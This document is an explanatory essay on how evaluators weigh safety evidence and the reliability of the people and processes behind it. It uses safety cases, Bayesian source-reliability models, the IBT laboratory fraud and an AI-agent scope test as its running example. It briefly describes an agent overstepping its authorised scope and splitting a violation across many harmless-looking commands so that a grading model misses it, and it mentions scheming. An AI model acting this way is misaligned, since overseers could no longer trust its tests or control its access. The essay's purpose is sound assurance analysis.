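# How evaluators judge the people, organisations and data processes behind safety evidence

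## Safety evidence and the people who produce it

Safety evidence is the set of test results, analyses and records that someone offers to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For AI systems, the evidence usually comes from the developer, the company that builds the system and wants to deploy it. The developer's employees and contractors design the tests, run them and write up the results. An evaluator, such as a regulator, auditor, government institute or outside reviewer, then has to decide whether to accept the evidence. The evaluator must judge whether the results support the safety claim and how far to trust the people, organisation and data handling behind them.

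Most of the vocabulary for these questions comes from safety engineering, which deals with aircraft, reactors, railways and other systems whose failure can kill people. Its central document is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the safety case's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Carmakers, healthcare bodies and builders of high-rise housing adopted it later, and since 2024 it has attracted considerable interest among people who work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

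Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, define the parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is the factual basis for justifying the claim, and an argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a claim made without justification. The top claim, that the system is adequately safe, is usually too vague to test directly, so engineers break it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test report or an analysis to support or refute.

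### A running example

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files and sending messages. The developer claims that the agent stays within its authorised scope, meaning that it accesses only the files, accounts and systems its user has permitted. To support the claim, the developer hires contractors to write 1,000 tasks. The agent attempts each one in a test environment, which saves a transcript of its actions. Staff and a grading model (a second language model instructed to spot violations) label the transcripts as within scope or outside it. Staff exclude some runs as faulty, count the labels and write a report for the evaluator.

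These steps, from designing the test to reporting the result, form an evidence chain. The chain has integrity if no step has altered, lost or selected information in a way that makes the report misleading. The evaluator in the example sees only the report.

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) list six ways software testing can fail to support a claim. The test cases may be badly defined or cover too little. The oracle, which decides whether an output is right, may be faulty. Testers may depart from the procedure or mistakenly test a different version of the system. The results may be corrupted between collection and analysis. All six failures have counterparts in the scope test.

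Contractors can weaken a safety test by writing tasks in which the agent would gain nothing by overstepping, many variations on a few situations, or instructions too vague to establish what the agent was allowed to do. An engineer may then test last month's version of the agent, or one with an extra filter that customers will not get. The test environment may block forbidden actions so thoroughly that the agent could not have overstepped. A run that crashed halfway can look like one in which the agent behaved well.

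At the labelling step, the grading model is part of the oracle. It may miss a violation that the agent spread over forty harmless-looking commands, and staff who read only the transcripts it flags will never find that violation. Staff may also settle doubtful cases the way their employer would like, perhaps without noticing. Whoever removes faulty runs may do so after seeing how they ended. An analysis script can count a missing label as a pass. A report can mislead even if every number is accurate, for instance by giving a violation rate without the number of excluded runs, or by presenting a test of file permissions as a test of scope in general. Most of these faults don't require dishonesty, and few would be visible in the report.

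### Trustworthiness and appropriateness

The faults concern either the trustworthiness of evidence or its appropriateness, which safety engineers treat separately. Evidence is trustworthy if it is what its producers say it is and they produced it soundly. It is appropriate if, assuming it is sound, it supports the claim the developer cites it for.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the difference between trustworthiness and appropriateness with a stress test, which an engineer cites to show that a component can tolerate the forces it will meet in service. If the technicians follow the procedure and record every reading correctly, but apply only half the force that the component will meet, their results are trustworthy but inappropriate for the claim. If the test plan calls for the right forces, but the technicians run out of time, skip half the trials and fill in the missing readings from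 memory, the test is appropriate but its results are untrustworthy. In the scope test, running the wrong version of the agent would make the results untrustworthy, while using tasks that give the agent no incentive to overstep would make them inappropriate.

The appropriateness of evidence depends on the exact wording of the claim. In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly propose that engineers can determine whether evidence is sufficient only by considering how well it addresses a specific, explicit claim. The same 1,000 transcripts might be enough to support the claim that the agent does not delete files outside its working folder, but far too few to support the claim that it stays within its scope. The trustworthiness of evidence depends much less on the claim, since an invented reading can't support any claim.

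Hawkins and colleagues say that the integrity of evidence is generally easier to argue than its appropriateness. This is plausible for engineers who have the logs and version records. An outside evaluator who has only the report may well find the opposite. A careful reader can compare the description of the tasks with the wording of the claim, but can't tell from a table of results whether anyone skipped half the trials.

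### Confidence arguments and assurance deficits

Engineers have traditionally put their reasons for trusting the evidence into the safety argument itself. Hawkins and colleagues complain that this produces long, rambling documents, padded with material included just in case, in which weak points are easy to overlook. They propose a safety argument that covers only the system's hazards and how the developer controls them, and a separate confidence argument that sets out the reasons for believing the evidence and the inferences. In the running example, the low rate of violations belongs in the safety argument, but if two people labelled each transcript without seeing each other's answers, that belongs in the confidence argument.

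A confidence argument has to persuade a sceptical reader that there are grounds for believing an assertion, that its writers have identified the gaps in their knowledge, and that the remaining gaps are tolerable. Such a gap is called an assurance deficit. It does not yet count for or against the system, since filling it might produce evidence that supports the claim or evidence that undermines it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a program that nobody has analysed for infinite loops. Before relying on the program always to return a value, an engineer should ask how likely an analysis would be to find such a loop.

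Their longer example is an imaginary insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. The word processor might have corrupted the document. They judge this deficit acceptable because there are no field reports of such faults, and because tests of the finished pump would expose an error in the document anyway. A patient might also have altered the pump, in which case even an accurate document would describe the wrong device. Here they point to the absence of reports of tampering and to the pump's own checks, which would probably detect it. The first concern is about the document's trustworthiness and the second is about its appropriateness. They assess both by considering how likely it is that contrary evidence exists, and how much it would weaken the rest of the argument.

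When a deficit is too large to accept, the developer can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent source of evidence, or gather more evidence at the weak point. An evaluator who doubted the labels in the scope test might ask an outsider to relabel a sample of the transcripts. The developer might instead confine the agent to accounts where a violation would do little harm. Nobody can eliminate every deficit, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend effort in proportion to the risk each one carries. The result depends a good deal on the judgement of whoever estimates that risk, and this is often someone on the side that wants the case accepted.

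### The factors that assessors look at

Hawkins and colleagues' pattern for a confidence argument has a placeholder for the attributes that make evidence trustworthy. Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014) drew these attributes from practice in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*. They first interviewed safety experts about what gave them confidence in a piece of evidence. Experienced assessors often formed an overall opinion first and explained their reasons only under further questioning. Many of those reasons concerned the people who had produced the evidence and how they had done so. The researchers then reviewed 16 checklists from the aerospace, avionics, railway and defence industries, 13 of them public, and found three factors that their first version lacked. The table lists the resulting factors for trustworthiness, with a question about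 the scope test for each.

| Factor | What it covers | A question about the scope test |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Knowledge of similar past work, competence, domain experience, and independence between the people who create the evidence and those who verify it | Does anyone check the labels other than the person who gave them? |
| Processes and techniques | Past use of the process, a clear definition that staff followed, and peer review of the outcomes | Did staff have a written rule for labelling before the runs began, and did they keep to it? |
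| Tools | Qualification under the relevant safety standard, and use within the limits of that qualification | Does anyone know how often the grading model errs on transcripts of this kind? |
| Content compliance | Scope and structure that fit the standard and the type of evidence | Does the report define a violation, and does it contain what a test report should? |
| Past use of the evidence | Earlier use of the same evidence in a similar context | Has this set of tasks supported a claim about a similar agent before? |

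The three late additions were the limits on a tool's qualified use, the required format of the document and its expected structure. So the interviews supplied nearly everything about people, and the checklists mostly added matters of form. But checklists can cover people too. Nair and colleagues quote questions from a railway checklist for hazard logs, which are running records of whatever might cause harm. The questions include whether someone other than the log's writer verifies it, and whether there are attendance records from the hazard workshops that give each participant's name, organisation and role. An evaluator can answer such questions from documents, without judging anyone's character.

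The list of questions about appropriateness is shorter. The assessor asks whether this type of evidence can play the role the argument gives it, and then whether this particular item does. Nair and colleagues also provide a method that combines an assessor's ratings into an overall level of confidence and lets the assessor admit ignorance.

They write that the list's completeness "cannot be guaranteed" because they drew on a small number of checklists from a fairly narrow range of industries. Their software lets users add their own factors. The support for the list is also thin. Nine practitioners answered a questionnaire after a presentation and a video demonstration, and six of them agreed that the range of factors was adequate, while one disagreed. The study did not test whether assessors who use the list reach better verdicts.

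This scheme has gaps for a case like the scope test. Independence means only that the person who checks a piece of evidence did not create it, and both people may work for the developer. Past use refers to a technique or a piece of evidence, so no factor specifically covers whether the organisation's earlier claims turned out to be true. The list also has no factor for the developer's stake in the result or for how staff chose which data to keep. An evaluator could add all of these, and probably should when the company has a launch date to meet.

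### Frontier AI in late 2026

The developers of frontier models produce much of the safety evidence about them. This evidence consists of test results, research posts and system cards, which are documents released with a model that describe its risks and safeguards. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made safety cases part of their safety frameworks. The British government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published sketches and templates for them.

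Outside evaluators have limited evidence to work with. Google DeepMind has published a safety case about scheming, the risk that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, and a team led by Stephen Barrett reviewed it in 2026. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that developers do not currently give their customers safety cases for the models themselves. A robotics company that wants to use a frontier model to write its product code also has to judge the model's safety, and without a safety case it would have to build its own argument. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier developers also have no established body of regulation and industry standards from which to derive their safety requirements. Developers do the testing and, to a large extent, still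 choose which hazards to test for.

Feakins and colleagues also complain that frontier safety cases tend to be justifications written after development has finished. Such a case amounts to a claim that the developer looked for problems and found none. They note that in aerospace, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the final tests are one step among many. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names after-the-fact assurance as a weakness of current safety-case practice in general, not just in AI, along with confirmation bias and the treatment of the case as a paperwork exercise. The people who write a safety case may therefore have known the conclusion they needed before they chose the evidence.

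Some of the evidence is also opinion, because a safety case may need someone to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that third parties find it hard to place much confidence in a developer's argument when such judgements are subjective or the reasoning behind them is not transparent. A good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this may no longer be true, because developers work under pressure to release quickly and AI tools can now generate documents that read coherently without any human understanding behind them.

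## Why the evaluator must judge the source as well as the claim

The evaluator of the scope test sees only the report. A low count of violations may mean that the agent keeps to its scope, or it may result from how the developer designed and ran the test, and the report could read the same in either case.

A careful reader can catch totals that don't add up, or results too regular to be real. But a competent team that wanted to mislead would avoid such slips, and a team that had honestly misjudged its own tasks would produce a consistent report. So the evaluator has to estimate how likely the team would have been to send this report if the agent had overstepped, and any such estimate is a belief about the source. An evaluator who takes the report at face value has in effect assumed that the team would never have sent it in that case.

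### A model of a source that may be unreliable

Let H be the claim that the system is safe, and h the evaluator's probability for H before the report arrives. The source is reliable with probability r. A reliable source reports "safe" if the system is safe and "unsafe" if it isn't. An unreliable source reports "safe" with probability a, whether or not the system is safe. Its report is like a coin toss if a is 0.5, and is always "safe" if a is 1.

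If the system is safe, a "safe" report can come from a reliable source, or from an unreliable one that happened to give that answer:

P("safe" | H) = r + (1 − r)a

If the system is unsafe, a reliable source would have reported so, and only an unreliable one can produce a "safe" report:

P("safe" | not H) = (1 − r)a

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these with the starting probability:

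P(H | "safe") = h[r + (1 − r)a] / {h[r + (1 − r)a] + (1 − h)(1 − r)a}

Suppose the evaluator starts undecided about whether the system is safe (h = 0.5), and an unreliable source has an even chance of reporting "safe" (a = 0.5). A "safe" report from a source that is probably reliable (r = 0.9) raises the probability that the system is safe to 0.95. An identically worded report from a source with r = 0.5 raises it only to 0.75, or to 0.67 if that source would always report "safe" when unreliable (a = 1).

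A favourable report multiplies the odds on H by 1 + r/[(1 − r)a], which is 19, 3 and 2 in these three cases. If an evaluator starts with a probability of 0.1, a "safe" report from the best of these sources raises it to about 0.68, so a single report from even a good source can't make up for a low starting probability.

Bad news from a source that leans towards good news is strong evidence, because such a source would seldom give it by accident. With r = 0.5 and a = 0.9, an "unsafe" report lowers an undecided evaluator's probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.08. A developer's admission that its agent overstepped therefore deserves more weight than its announcement that the agent did not.

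The model is a simple case of one that Bovens and Hartmann (2002) built for scientific measurements in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. Their instrument is either fully reliable or no better than a randomiser, and the experimenter doesn't know which. The idea of giving a witness a reliability number is much older. *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous* traces it to a formula of Condorcet's, and argues that a single number leaves out too much about the situation in which a witness speaks. This concern applies to evaluators too, since a company may count violations accurately and still be very bad at designing tasks. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compare several models of this kind, all of which estimate the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source together.

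Bovens and Hartmann also separate the hypothesis from what the instrument measures, which they call a testable consequence. The consequence holds with probability p if the hypothesis is true and with a smaller probability q if it is false. The formula above assumes a perfect test, with p = 1 and q = 0. In their numerical example, p is 3/4, q is 1/4, and h, r and a are all 1/2, so a positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis only to 5/8.

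The gap between p and q measures what safety engineers call the appropriateness of the evidence, while r measures its trustworthiness. An undecided evaluator who fully trusts the source but has this weak test reaches 0.75. They would also reach 0.75 with a perfect test from a half-trusted source, if a is 0.5. The same number can therefore result from quite different problems, and better tasks would help with the weak test but not with the half-trusted source.

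### What repeated good news is worth

When an evaluator has doubts, a developer may offer to run the test again. Whether this helps depends on a, the probability that an unreliable source reports "safe". If an unreliable source answers at random, it is unlikely to produce a long run of "safe" reports, so each one makes it more likely that the source is reliable. If an unreliable source would report "safe" every time, another favourable report is to be expected even from an unreliable source. The table gives the probability that the system is safe after several favourable reports on the same question, with h and r at 0.5.

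| Favourable reports | One source, a = 0.5 | One source, a = 1 | Separate independent sources, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

With a = 1, the probability stays at 0.67 however many reports the source sends. Bovens and Hartmann require a to be below 1, so this is the limit of their model, but with a = 0.99 the probability would rise too slowly to matter. A new source does help, provided that its errors are independent of the old one's. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a second report is worth more from a new source than from the old one when (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than one half, which is always true if a is 0.5 or more. An evaluator who suspects that a developer leans towards good news should therefore pay for another source before paying for another run.

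They also found that a second favourable report can lower belief in the hypothesis. This can happen when one instrument tests two different consequences of the hypothesis, each unlikely even if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a safe agent would complete a batch of confusing tasks without a violation only 30% of the time, and an unsafe agent 5% of the time. The source has a 0.5 probability of being reliable and, if unreliable, reports a clean result 90% of the time. One clean batch raises an undecided evaluator's belief in safety to 0.56, but a clean result on a second, different batch lowers it to 0.53. The probability that the source is reliable drops from 0.5 to 0.16 after the first result and to 0.05 after the second, because a reliable source would rarely report two clean batches even if the agent were safe.

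All these figures depend on r and a, which the model can't supply and nobody has measured for any AI developer. The model can still be used to check an evaluator's reasoning, because someone who starts undecided and ends up 95% confident in a report must also accept some combination of r and a that gives that result.

### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

American regulators learned in the 1970s the risk of judging a report without judging its source. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) tested chemicals on animals for the companies that sold them. It was the largest private laboratory of its kind in the United States, and The Amicus Journal (1983) put its output at 22,000 toxicology studies over a quarter of a century. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on such studies because they could not test thousands of products themselves.

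Conditions in the laboratory would have ruined many of the studies even if everyone had been honest. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, later described loose rats that chewed the feet of the caged ones. Dead animals decayed until their tissues were useless for examination, and staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording the change. Smith also testified that Paul Wright, who ran the rat studies, gave him body weights to fill gaps in the records. He said he had watched Wright make the numbers up.

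A 1981 federal indictment centred on a study of TCC, an antibacterial ingredient in soap. Prosecutors charged that the report described a 24-month study, although many of the animals had been in it for much less time, and that its mortality tables left out deaths. Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto, the laboratory's largest customer and the maker of TCC, and had returned to Monsanto before the investigation began.

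Customers could influence the wording too. In 1975 IBT sent Monsanto a draft report on PCBs, a family of industrial insulating chemicals. The draft described one PCB as slightly tumour-causing. A Monsanto manager asked the laboratory to write that the chemical did not appear to cause cancer, and the laboratory complied. For a customer with that much influence over the conclusions, *a* was presumably close to 1.

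IBT's reports looked scientifically rigorous, so exposing the fraud required checking the data behind them. According to Monsanto's *Testing fraud* (2005), FDA inspectors on a routine visit in 1976 found that the reports did not match IBT's raw data. EPA then ordered an audit of every IBT study that companies had used to support a pesticide registration.

The audit assessed whether a study was trustworthy separately from whether it was appropriate. EPA's staff first checked whether the raw data supported the final report. They asked whether the study's design met the agency's guidelines only if the study passed this check or was at least reliable enough to supplement other data. According to EPA's summary of the review, they then searched the rest of the data on each chemical to see which failed studies needed replacing.

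The summary covered 801 studies on 140 pesticides. The best available breakdown is in *IBT ↔︎ FRAWLEY OVERLAP*, an anonymous analysis of a machine-read scan, which lists 131 studies as valid and about 584 as invalid. The invalid studies are about 73% of the total, but the analysis gives 74%, so the scan may have garbled a digit. Other accounts give higher figures. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* reported in July 1983 that EPA had found all 801 tests invalid. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), a campaigning article, draws on the transcript of an EPA meeting at which the agency accepted that more than 80% were invalid. In the same meeting, one official maintained that IBT had done many studies satisfactorily, while a consultant to the agency said that few were free of discrepancies, errors and omissions.

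The studies EPA called invalid include some that nobody had shown to be false, because EPA counted a study as invalid if the pesticide's maker had initially chosen not to audit it. EPA did not review a study at all if the maker had named a replacement and agreed to give up the old one. Once EPA had lost trust in the laboratory, it shifted the burden of proof to the companies that had relied on it. By April 1982, the agency presumed that a company had to replace a failed study unless the company could convince EPA otherwise.

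In October 1983 a court in Chicago found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and of making false statements to the government. By then regulators had begun setting rules for the laboratories themselves. FDA issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules in December 1978, after inspections in the 1970s showed that some safety studies fell short of acceptable practice. EPA (1983) adopted similar standards and named the IBT allegations as its reason for proposing them. The rules covered how laboratories were run, cared for their animals, documented tests and handled data, not whether any chemical was toxic. They were meant to raise r and to make laboratories keep records from which an inspector could estimate it. Campaigners such as ENSSER, a European scientists' network, object that compliance doesn't guarantee good science.

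### Is this an ad hominem?

An ad hominem argument attacks the person making a claim instead of the claim. Logic textbooks usually treat it as a fallacy, and a developer could reasonably object that an evaluator's distrust of the company doesn't make its agent any less safe.

When an evaluator can check the reasoning in full, as with a mathematical proof, the character of whoever wrote it makes no difference. But the evaluator can't check a developer's statement that staff ran 1,000 tasks and found four violations in that way. They have to take someone's word for it, so that person's reliability becomes one of the premises.

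In their safety-case templates, Bloomfield and colleagues divide the reasons against a claim, which they call defeaters, into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, without being a reason to believe the opposite. They give personal bias as one example of a source of doubt. If the evaluator learns that a grader was biased, this undercuts the low count of violations, but it doesn't show that the agent committed more.

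In the model, a completely unreliable source has r = 0, and the formula then returns h, the probability the evaluator held before reading the report. An evaluator who concluded that the system is unsafe because the source is bad would be committing the fallacy. The IBT audit showed that EPA could no longer use 584 studies as grounds for thinking the products safe, but it didn't show that those studies had concealed poisons.

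Regulators can agree about a source and still disagree about what to do next. After investigators uncovered misconduct at Cetero, a company that tested medicines for drug makers, the European Medicines Agency pulled seven medicines it had tested from the market. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* describes a slower response in the United States, where the FDA told companies to repeat, reanalyse or audit many of the tests and let some companies miss the deadlines. Leaving a drug on sale is easier to defend if there was good reason to think it safe before the discredited test than if that test was most of the evidence.

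The rule that a bad source only takes belief back to h assumes that the source's reliability is unrelated to whether the claim is true. This is reasonable for a contract laboratory, which didn't make the chemicals it tested. It may not hold for a frontier AI developer, which both builds the system and tests it, because a company that is careless about testing may well be careless about safety in general.

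Suppose that half of all developers are careful. Their systems are safe 80% of the time, and they are reliable sources with probability 0.9. For the other half, who are careless, these figures are 20% and 0.1. Across all developers, h and r still average 0.5, but with a = 0.5, a favourable report from an unknown developer now raises belief that the system is safe to 0.70 instead of 0.75. If the evaluator then learns that the developer is careless, belief falls to 0.23, far below the initial 0.5. The figures are invented, but the direction of the effect is real. When a company tests its own product, evidence about the source can also be evidence about the product.

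Discovering a deliberate falsification may also count against the system, because people have less reason to invent good results when the real ones are good. It doesn't always, because people may also invent data to fill in measurements they never took, as happened with some of the rat weights at IBT.

The objection does point to a real danger. If an evaluator sets r low and a at 1, no favourable report from the developer can remove the suspicion, because further reports leave the probability unchanged. The evaluator needs grounds that bear on accuracy, such as missing records or earlier misreporting, and the developer should be able to answer them. Dislike of a company's politics or its chief executive isn't a reason to change r.

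### Evidence about evidence

If the evaluator needs evidence that a source is reliable, that evidence must come from another source. For example, an auditor may have inspected the developer and found its procedures sound. The evaluator then needs evidence about the auditor, and then about whoever vouched for the auditor, so the checking seems to have no end.

The same arithmetic shows why the chain can be short. With h, r and a again at 0.5, a favourable report alone gives 0.75. Suppose an auditor then approves the developer as a reliable source. The evaluator thinks the auditor is reliable with probability 0.8, and that an unreliable auditor would approve nine in ten developers whether or not they were reliable. The approval raises r to about 0.84 and belief in the safety claim to 0.92. If the evaluator's trust in the auditor were only 0.5, belief in the claim would be 0.84, so a large change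 of opinion about the auditor moves the conclusion by eight percentage points. Doubts about whoever accredited the auditor would affect the conclusion only by changing the evaluator's trust in the auditor. An evaluator can stop when further checking could no longer change the decision.

An evaluator also doesn't need to be certain about r. For a single report, only the average of the possible values matters. Someone who thinks r is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 should respond to the first report exactly as someone who is sure it is 0.5. Their responses would differ as more reports came in.

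Evaluators can also check a source without relying on another person's testimony. Bovens and Hartmann discuss calibration, which means comparing an instrument's results with those of a more reliable one. An evaluator could label fifty transcripts by hand and see how often the developer's grading model agrees. They also discuss support from a theory of how the instrument works. An engineer who understands the logging software, and knows that the agent has no permission to write to the log, has a reason to trust the log that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. FDA's inspectors at IBT compared the laboratory's reports with the raw data rather than asking another laboratory to vouch for it.

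The objection still has force, because checking costs money and institutions often stop well before the point that a calculation would recommend. GAO, the auditor of the US federal government, found that from 2009 to 2013 EPA inspected between 51 and 80 pesticide-testing laboratories a year, out of an estimated 1,400. That is about one visit per laboratory every 18 to 27 years, on average. The rules can't be much more reliable than the inspections that enforce them. In 1991, long after the Good Laboratory Practice rules took effect, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probes Claim That Lab Falsified Data on Pesticides* reported on alleged falsification at another contractor, Craven Laboratories, and EPA identified more than a hundred studies that the laboratory had performed since 1975. An evaluator who relies on a certificate should at least find out when someone last checked what it certifies.

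### Judging the product alone

An evaluator could try to judge the product and ignore the people who made it. Boland, Cleraux and Fong (2010) took this approach in *Toward a Preliminary Framework for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Software*, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. They placed the people and processes behind the software "beyond the scope of this project" and assumed that trustworthiness is "product-based (not process-based)". They called their framework work in progress and did not argue that people are irrelevant, but it is a useful example because they described in some detail what a score for the product alone would look like.

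The score is a "trustworthy factor" between 0 and 1, the ratio of the software's actual trustworthiness to the maximum possible. An assessor rates the software from 0 to 1 on attributes such as safety, security and usability. The assessor multiplies the ratings of critical attributes together, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The assessor then multiplies this product by the weighted sum of the ratings for less important attributes. Software with 0.9 for safety and 0.8 for security, both critical, and 0.5 for usability as its only lesser attribute would score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The assessor can also give weights to the critical attributes, but these cancel out in the basic version of the formula.

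There are good reasons to judge only the product. Able and honest engineers sometimes build bad software, and customers have to use the software regardless of who built it. This approach also leaves less room for prejudice and lets an unknown company compete with a famous one.

In this framework, an assessor uses evidence to rate each attribute. If the developer collected that evidence, the ratings already depend on its people and processes. Suppose the safety rating of 0.9 rests on a doctored test and should have been 0.3. The true score is then 0.12, but nothing in the formula would reveal the difference. Boland and colleagues allow for an uncertainty term and leave open how to calculate it. But they describe it as plus or minus some amount, which suits random error better than errors that favour the source.

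The framework also relies on people elsewhere, since its weights come from a consensus over questionnaire answers. Boland and colleagues also suggest that software has a better claim to be trustworthy if a large share of its many evaluators give it high scores. This is sensible only if the evaluators reached their scores separately. If they all copied the developer's test results into the formula, a hundred high scores would provide no more evidence than one.

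Judging the product alone works best when the evaluator can measure it directly. An evaluator with a copy of the agent, and enough time and money to write and run new tasks, could learn most of what the scope test was supposed to establish without asking who labelled the developer's transcripts. But the evaluator would still have to trust that the copy is the same version customers will get, with the same filters and permissions, and usually only the developer can vouch for that.

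## Qualifications, competence and independence of the people involved

Someone at the developer wrote the tasks for the scope test, someone labelled the transcripts, and someone counted the labels. In *Evidencing a Competent Team*, a chapter on clinical software, Stavert-Dobson (2016) argues that nobody can have confidence in a safety case without some assurance that the people who built it are competent. An organisation can provide that assurance by assessing its staff's skills and keeping the results for outsiders to see.

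Nair and colleagues quote a railway checklist for hazard logs that has two questions about independence and two about competence. The table adapts these questions to the three groups of people in the scope test.

| Railway question | Task writers | Graders | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone other than the log's developer verify it? | Did anyone else check that each task gave the agent a reason to overstep? | Did a second person label the transcripts without seeing the first label? | Did anyone else repeat the count from the raw labels? |
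| Does the record name the manager the team reports to? | Who hired the contractors and accepted their work? | Does the graders' manager also answer for the launch date? | Who could change the report before it left the company? |
| Are there attendance records with names, organisations and roles? | Who wrote which tasks, and for which employer? | Who labelled which transcripts, and who attended the training? | Who decided which runs to exclude? |
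| Is there information on the team's competence? | Have their tasks ever caught an agent overstepping? | How many violations did they find in transcripts with known answers? | Have they analysed tests with missing or faulty runs before? |

A "yes" to the original questions shows only that a record exists. A folder of CVs would be enough for a "yes" to the last question, whatever the CVs contained, so the evaluator also has to read the records.

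### Qualification, skill and experience

The evaluator asks what degrees, licences and certificates a person holds and who issued them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival experts, treats a credential as a report from other experts that they once judged this person to have mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental to the field. Those methods may have little to do with the present task. A doctorate in machine learning, for example, is weak evidence that its holder would notice an agent reading a mailbox the user never gave it access to. The lack of a credential can also mislead. Clark, in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, warns that relying on formal qualifications undervalues expertise acquired outside the usual academic path. The best grader on a team might, for example, be a former system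 administrator with no degree.

Testing people on the work itself gives more direct evidence of competence than their qualifications do. The evaluator can ask a grader to label transcripts with known answers, or give an analyst a data set with a planted fault. Task writers can show that their tasks catch an agent that is known to overstep. Such a trial shows whether people can do the job, but they may be less careful during routine work, after hundreds of transcripts. The trial is also weak evidence if the grader's own team wrote the answer key, since the grader and the key may share a mistake.

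Expertise does not protect people from ordinary errors of judgement either. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. He also maintains that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This strong claim applies more to an ambiguous transcript, where the grader must guess what the user meant to permit, than to a log entry that plainly records a forbidden action.

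To assess domain experience, the evaluator asks which field people have worked in and for how long. The scope test requires knowledge of AI agents and of the accounts and file permissions they use. Experienced people know what normal activity looks like, but they may know much less about handling evidence. Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations*, interviewed practitioners at six European companies that make or support vehicles and medical systems. Most had worked in their domain for over ten years, yet their organisations failed to recognise relevant documents as security evidence. The researchers attributed this partly to gaps in education. Their sample was small and drawn from their own contacts. Many other companies they approached replied that nobody there was working on the subject yet, so the problem may be worse elsewhere.

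Nair and colleagues list earlier work on the same kind of evidence as a separate factor, and they want the assessor to record the context of that work. The evaluator of the scope test would ask which agents the team has tested before and what faults it found in its own tests. People who have done this work should know where it tends to go wrong, but they may also keep writing, out of habit, tasks that last year's agent would fail and this one would pass. Even a long record of earlier tests is poor evidence of skill if nobody ever found out whether the results were right.

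An evaluator can't add up such assessments for every member of a large team. Clark points out that one experiment at the Large Hadron Collider has 2,926 listed authors. Author lists can leave out people who did important work and include famous people who did little, and membership changes during a long project. A good group may also work better than its members' individual merits suggest. For the scope test, it makes sense to start with anyone whose mistakes nobody else would catch, such as an analyst who alone decides which runs to exclude. A sensitivity analysis can show whether doubts about that person would change the verdict.

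### Goldman's five grounds for choosing between experts

Goldman imagines a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and can't judge the subject directly. He lists five kinds of evidence that could justify trusting one expert over the other: the arguments each presents, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. An evaluator usually knows more than Goldman's layperson but often has only one source to judge, and may have to bring in an outside tester as the second expert.

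Goldman distinguishes two ways a listener can use an argument. The listener may be able to check the premises and see that they support the conclusion. If the subject is too technical for that, the listener can still judge the experts by how they answer objections. Suppose the outside tester says that the test environment blocked every forbidden action, and the developer's engineers produce logs of forbidden actions that went through. The evaluator now has some reason to trust the engineers, even if the evaluator cannot interpret every line of the logs. If the engineers never answer the tester's objection, that counts against them. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign of expertise, because debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject. Clark adds that judging people by such performances can disadvantage those with accents and non-native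 speakers of English.

Agreement from other experts is worth having only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with the same Bayesian arithmetic that applies to reports from a developer. Let H be the claim that a transcript contains no violation. When grader X accepts H, the odds on H rise by the ratio

P(X accepts H | H) / P(X accepts H | not H)

When grader Y then accepts H as well, the odds are multiplied again, by

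P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and not H)

If Y always agrees with X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman shows that this can also happen when Y sometimes disagrees with X. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is still 1.

Suppose each grader passes 95% of clean transcripts and 20% of those with a violation. A pass from one grader multiplies the odds that a transcript is clean by 4.75. If a second grader works separately, makes independent errors and also passes the transcript, the combined factor is about 22.6. If the second grader sees the first label and copies it, right or wrong, the factor stays at 4.75. A developer's statement that "two people reviewed every transcript" is compatible with either figure, so the evaluator has to ask whether the second person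 could see the first label.

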